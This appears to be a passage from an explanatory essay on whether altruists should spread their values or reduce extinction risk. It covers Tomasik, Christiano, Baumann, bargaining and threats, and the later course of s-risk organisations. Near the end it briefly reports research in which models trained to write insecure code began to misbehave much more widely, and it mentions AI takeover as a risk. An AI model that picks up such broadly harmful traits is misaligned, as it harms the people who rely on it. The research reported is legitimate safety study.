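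The commenter who had brought up paperclips questioned this. If the chance of extinction is 20 per cent and human-level AI arrives this century, there is an 80 per cent chance that humans will control it. The commenter thought that in most of those cases AI would favour particular values or give most of the power to particular groups, as has happened throughout history. Even in democracies, rich people have far more power than ordinary citizens. Dickens replied that he hadn't considered this especially likely but found it plausible, and that missing it after many hours of thought made him less sure he could reason about the far future at all.

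MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that lock-in could come early. Until now, rulers have died, their heirs have had other ideas, and institutions have drifted from their founders' purposes. Advanced AI could end this. Suppose the government of a dominant power wants to preserve its constitution forever. It can train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, put the AI in charge of the army and police, and store copies in many places. As later versions learn and change, the government can use the original to check them.

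A government doesn't have to manage all this at once. If it can secure its power for ten years, it can use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

He also describes a scenario similar to Tomasik's separate regions of space. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first may keep them indefinitely. Settlement could begin soon after AI speeds up technological progress, because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way might take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours.

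MacAskill thinks events in our lifetimes are "reasonably likely" to have lasting effects, though he isn't confident. In August 2025 he cited forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus of a 77 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover.

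If lock-in comes this early, fading matters much less. Early lock-in also weakens two of the arguments for leaving values alone. Patient people may not have time to gain the influence that Christiano expected, a point Moorhouse and MacAskill make about arguments of this kind. Survival may also leave less time for reflection than Dickens hoped. A related argument is that survivors could later decide against colonising space if it looked harmful, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz had already noted that the people who would create the worst futures are the least likely to use that option. In their model, where the value of the future has a 90 per cent range from −0.9 to 0.9, the option is worth only 0.07.

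Even extinction may be less permanent than it looks. In the Forethought essay on lock-in, MacAskill says that if humans died out but most other mammals didn't, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If those civilisations were as good as ours on average, preventing human extinction might be worth 75 per cent less than it seems. Bob would then have to treat an X of 0.1 per cent as 0.025 per cent. On Tomasik's version of the formula, advocacy would be four times as valuable as reducing extinction risk, even after losing nine-tenths of its effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the replacement civilisations to be worse than our descendants, because our considered preferences probably depend on being human. But few humans share Bob's preferences, so he has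 less reason than most people to favour his own species.

A serious drawback of early lock-in for Bob is that it favours people who already have power. If star systems go to whoever arrives first or to the highest bidder, people with spacecraft or a great deal of money have an advantage, and five thousand people who like utilitronium may have neither.

Bob might therefore do better to think about what his converts will do over the next few decades than about what the public will believe in a thousand years. Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017) treats advocacy partly as a way to build a movement by inspiring more people to work on the problems the advocate cares about. These people could have a lasting effect even if public opinion later reverted, provided they influenced a decision that remained in place. Despite his doubts, Dickens thought that persuading AI researchers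 to care more about animals might be the most effective thing anyone could do, and he didn't see anyone doing it.

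## Is spreading values a contest, and how did that criticism shape s-risk work?

If the egoist, the number theorist and the missionary all follow the same advice as Bob, nobody will be left to guard against extinction. Tomasik discusses this in Objection 3 and compares it to a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by overusing it.

Tomasik isn't very worried. He thinks total extinction risk would hardly change if every effective altruist stopped working on it overnight, because most of it depends on economic and political forces they can't control, and because everyone else would still care about their grandchildren. He also doubts that many people would follow Bob into advocacy. If nine friends with other values did, the world would lose ten times as much safety work as Bob could have done, but advocacy might still be 10 or 100 times as effective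 as safety work.

The nine friends are a bigger problem than Tomasik allows. On his lower guess, Bob's advocacy is worth ten times Bob's safety work, so nine followers cancel the whole advantage. The claim that effective altruists hardly matter to the total is also a poor fit for AI safety. If the staff of its two main organisations had left in 2014 to promote their favourite values, very little of the field would have remained.

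Bob's choice also affects everyone else. If he doubles the supporters of utilitronium from 5,000 to 10,000 out of 500 million, everyone else's share of the future falls by about 0.001 per cent. If he could have raised P by 0.1 per cent instead, they lose about a hundred times as much from the missed gain in safety as from the lost supporters. A tiny group's recruiting does little harm to others, but they may lose its help with a shared problem.

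### Christiano's objection

Recruiting does more damage between larger groups. Christiano published *Against moral advocacy* on 13 June 2013, about ten weeks after Tomasik's essay. It discusses attempts to make people care more about, for example, animals, God or their ancestors, in the hope of eventually changing how society uses its resources. In Baumann's summary, a group that spreads its values prompts others to spread opposing ones, and nothing changes in the end.

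*Considerations for growing the pie*, a later post on LessWrong, quotes some of Christiano's reasoning. People with different values can use their resources to enlarge a shared pie or to get a larger slice for themselves. Each would much prefer a world in which everyone enlarged the pie.

An invented example shows why they might not do it. Two camps each have half the support, and P is 0.50. Each camp can work either on safety, which adds 0.02 to P, or on advocacy, which raises its share from 0.50 to 0.55 unless the other camp advocates too. A camp's payoff is P times its share, and it gets nothing from a future the other camp controls.

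| | Other camp works on safety | Other camp advocates |
|---|---|---|
| **This camp works on safety** | 0.54 × 0.50 = 0.270 | 0.52 × 0.45 = 0.234 |
| **This camp advocates** | 0.52 × 0.55 = 0.286 | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.250 |

Each camp gets more by advocating, whatever the other does. But if both advocate, each gets 0.25 instead of the 0.27 it would get if both did safety work. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they use "defection" for the choice that benefits each side individually but leaves both worse off when both make it. Under Tomasik's formula, both camps should defect, since advocacy raises a camp's support by 10 per cent and safety work raises P by only 4 per cent.

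The dilemma depends on advocacy being fairly effective. If it moved the share by less than about 1.9 percentage points, each camp would do better with safety work anyway.

Christiano offers a reason for a camp to cooperate even when it could gain by defecting. He asks us to imagine playing against a perfect copy of ourselves that has existed for only a few seconds. The copy will almost certainly choose as we do, so we should cooperate. He then asks how different the other player has to become before we should defect. He says he would often cooperate without a realistic hope that the other side would return the favour, and he thinks similar reasoning applies to groups. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extends the idea to people who reason alike in distant parts of a very large universe. Tomasik had considered this kind of argument in his essay and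 thought our choices are probably too weakly connected to other people's for it to work.

Christiano's practical reasons don't depend on disputed decision theory. Altruists achieve much of what they do because the world broadly supports them, and people are more willing to help with projects they believe are good. He also wants to give some weight to other people's preferences, even when those preferences would still differ from his after reflection.

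A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the people who do best in real life take as much of the pie as they can while persuading everyone else to make it bigger. The commenter suggested setting up protections beforehand, such as free software licences, which stop a project's leader from shutting out the volunteers once they have finished the work. The post allows some self-defence, including responding in kind. Bob would be unwise to spend his whole budget on safety just because he trusts the missionary to do the same.

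### Tomasik's change of mind

Tomasik later put a note at the top of his essay saying he disagrees with it "insofar as it encourages defection on multi-agent prisoner's dilemmas". He had resisted Christiano's arguments at first but was coming to find the strategic value of compromise more persuasive than he had realised.

This retraction is narrow, because Tomasik doesn't withdraw the arithmetic or the claim that survival alone won't bring about rare values. He still defends spreading values by using arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about, and he thinks people should welcome that. He objects to pure self-promotion because it uses up resources that could go to projects benefiting everyone.

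Tomasik (2013) first wrote *Gains from Trade through Compromise* on 26 July, six weeks after Christiano's post. In it, he illustrates the difference with a campaigner against the death penalty. If she uses facts and careful reasoning, she makes society better informed, and many of the people she persuades will be glad she changed their minds. If she uses deceptive images and ominous music, she only takes supporters from the other side.

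But listeners disagree about which methods are fair. Tomasik imagines a farmer who believes African Americans should be slaves and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Even a sound argument harms him by his own standards. Tomasik suggests the campaigners might give him a couple of shirts in return for letting them persuade him.

Bob's campaign could include both kinds of persuasion. Explaining what minds made of utilitronium might experience, and why that could matter, would help people reflect. Choosing an attractive name to hide from people that they are agreeing to something they reject would be much closer to the ominous music.

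### Bargains and threats

In Tomasik's main example of compromise, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most habitats disappear. Whichever side builds artificial general intelligence first will control the future. The two sides have equal chances, and each values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so the expected value for each is 50.

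But the ecologists care more about the variety of species and about large, majestic animals than about the number of termites. The welfarists could offer to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, choosing those that matter least to the ecologists and keeping some of every species. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 per cent as good as total victory, so both sides would get 60 for certain.

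The terms of such a bargain depend on each side's power. In Tomasik's example, if the ecologists had an 80 per cent chance of winning, the standard Nash bargaining method would give them about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Both would do better than by fighting, but the stronger side would still get much more of what it wants.

Compromise therefore doesn't remove the reason to recruit, since a group that grows before negotiations begin gets better terms. It may instead move part of the contest earlier. Tomasik says he wouldn't settle early for small concessions, because he thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering could grow a lot.

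People also pass up deals that look easy. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* describes two co-workers who each plan to give $1,000, one to a gun rights charity and the other to a gun control charity. An onlooker tells them they are in a zero-sum battle, where one side can gain only what the other loses. In 2008 Ord proposed that opposing charities take offsetting amounts from their funds and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik hadn't heard of an organisation that does this, and he suggests that each side may think its dollars achieve more than the other side's.

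Bob has a further difficulty because he values each galaxy of utilitronium as much as the last, so half the galaxies for certain are worth no more to him than an even chance of getting them all. To gain much from a deal, he needs a partner who wants something different. Forethought imagines that most people would be satisfied with a fairly ordinary utopia in the Milky Way and would leave every other reachable galaxy to a minority of total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. Both groups would get almost everything they want. Two groups that each want to fill the whole universe in their own way would usually gain much less from a deal.

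People may face a version of Objection 3 again once they own their galaxies. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a galaxy and can fill it with either simulations of themselves or something everyone values. Each has a selfish reason to choose the simulations, but they would all be better off if they all chose what everyone values.

Threats could spoil these bargains. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless a group that does care hands over its resources. The group might lose most of what it has even if nobody carries out a threat. Forethought warns that if people use even a small part of the future's resources to carry out threats, they could destroy most of the future's value, according to views that give bad things much more weight than good ones. Suffering-focused altruists hold such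 views, so they have an especially strong reason to worry about how powerful agents will bargain.

### Are the camps really opposed?

In 2017, Baumann, who holds a suffering-focused view, defended advocacy partly by questioning how deep these conflicts are. He says that people with different values almost never want exactly opposite things, and that nobody wants to minimise total welfare.

Suppose each of the two camps now values a future that the other controls at half as much as one of its own. If both work on safety, each gets 0.405. A camp that switches to advocacy gets 0.403, so it no longer gains by defecting. It would gain only if it valued the other's future at less than about 44 per cent of its own. Many altruists probably value each other's futures more than that. Bob, however, may value an ordinary future at only a thousandth of one full of utilitronium.

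Baumann overstates his case, though, when he says that even pure promotion is positive-sum unless the two sets of values are completely opposite. When a supporter moves from one camp to the other, one camp gains exactly what the other loses, however much they have in common. His claim that hardly anyone is hurt when an egoist becomes an altruist is more plausible.

Like Tomasik, Baumann sees nothing uncooperative in advocacy that helps people reflect. He objects only to the part that simply promotes the advocate's values. Even then, he notes, people don't always have to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, although cooperating is probably a good strategy when they will meet again. In ordinary politics, parties campaign for their own values and then compromise in parliament, which he admits isn't ideal but thinks works fairly well.

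Tomasik's most useful argument for suffering-focused altruists may be that they don't need to win. Societies that care little about farm animals still require stunning before slaughter and enforce basic welfare laws, which he thinks prevent a large part of the suffering. A minority that cares about suffering might secure similar protections in future while asking little of anyone else. He warns, however, that factory farming is still horrific, and that a little concern prevents much suffering only if it covers all sentient beings, whereas most people who love dogs do nothing for farm animals.

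### If survival itself adds suffering

Tomasik says Objection 3 may be important for people who favour space colonisation, which he doesn't. Suppose one of the two camps prioritises reducing suffering, and values a future it controls at 0 and a future the other camp controls at −1. It gets −0.27 if both camps work on safety and −0.25 if both advocate, so it would rather they both advocate than cooperate on survival.

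The two camps can still make a deal. Suppose the suffering-focused camp stops recruiting and stays out of safety work, while the other camp continues its safety work and agrees to protections that halve the suffering in any future it controls. The suffering-focused camp then gets −0.13, much better than the −0.234 it would get by recruiting while the other camp worked on safety. The other camp gets 0.26, minus whatever value it loses by providing the protections, compared with 0.25 if both recruit.

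Tomasik suggests, roughly, that he is willing to let other people pursue space colonisation because they care about it so much, and he hopes that they will maintain safeguards against suffering in return. It would be hard to make them keep this agreement once they had spread through space and nobody could stop them. He thinks it is urgent to find out how compromises could hold in these conditions.

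### From the essay to s-risk organisations

The clearest documented influence of the 2013 essay is on Jacy Reese Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute in 2017 to study how societies come to care about more kinds of beings. In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, Anthis (2018) argues that widening humanity's moral circle should take priority over AI alignment, the work of getting an AI to behave as its designers intend. Anthis cites Tomasik's essay for the point that most people already want to prevent extinction. A particularly important reason to work on the moral circle, Anthis argues, is that humanity has more self-interest in alignment than in widening the moral circle. Anthis also concedes that technical research is probably easier than social change.

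Anthis worries less about the charge that spreading values starts a contest. People don't tell Anthis that they like to keep their moral circles small, and few seem to hold this as a deep value. Widening the circle to other vertebrates may therefore meet little resistance, though Anthis expects more opposition to including insects, and still more to including simple computer programs. Anthis adds that some people also object to AI alignment work, so advocates aren't alone in acting against someone's wishes.

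Tomasik's other work was also influential. Anthis also cites his essays on whether civilisations will preserve their goals, on evolution in the far future, and on suffering under aligned and unaligned AI. Baumann gives Tomasik as an example of how influential one advocate can be, for his pioneering work on wild-animal suffering. The 2013 essay became a standard reference on this question. The EA Forum's topic page on moral advocacy lists it as further reading, with the replies by Christiano and Baumann.

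The institute that Tomasik co-founded, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, publishes his essay on compromise on its website. In 2018 Anthis described the institute as a strong advocate of cooperation with other effective altruists. Christiano's criticism may have contributed to this, but Tomasik says the compromise essay draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas, and he names Jonah Sinick's writings as an influence alongside Christiano's.

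By 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk was working mainly on AI. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes research on how to reduce conflict and promote cooperation among powerful AI systems. In January of that year, Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director. He had spent six years thinking that s-risk reduction was the most important thing in the world, but had become increasingly convinced that "we are clueless about the sign" of attempts to reduce s-risks, meaning that we can't tell whether they reduce expected suffering or increase it. He thought the same might be true of attempts to improve total welfare in general.

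The other conceptual researchers had reached similar views, but the rest of the staff and the board hadn't. Clifton moved partly into grantmaking for animal welfare, though he wasn't confident that this avoided the problem. His successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously and decided the work should continue.

Clifton's doubt is in one way more troubling for advocates than Christiano's worry that they would gain at other people's expense, because if Clifton is right, they may not know whether they gain at all. Baumann had argued that winning supporters is a fairly safe bet because people who share our values will usually do things we approve of. He had also noticed a possible exception in the many animal rights advocates who support preserving wilderness, which might increase suffering if wild animals' lives are mostly bad.

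The Center responded partly by studying the problem directly. Taylor (2025), in *Summer Update 2025*, describes tools for working out which interventions reduce s-risks and when to use them, because many intuitive approaches backfire. Other researchers at the Center were studying how language models acquire harmful traits during training. In one case, models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave much more widely. Taylor left that August to join Forethought, largely because she didn't share the Center's suffering-focused ethics.

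Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) lists two research streams, one on these model "personas" and one on safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents deal with each other that leaves none of them worse off than they would otherwise be. For example, two AIs might agree that if their negotiations fail, they will accept the result a fight would have produced, without the damage.

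Agents may still refuse an arrangement like this. Each side may demand more if failed negotiations do less harm, and an agent may worry about what its willingness to join signals to the other side. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research overview* lists work on when such obstacles can be overcome. It also lists plans by Anthony DiGiovanni, the critic of optimism about human survival, to continue this research in 2027.
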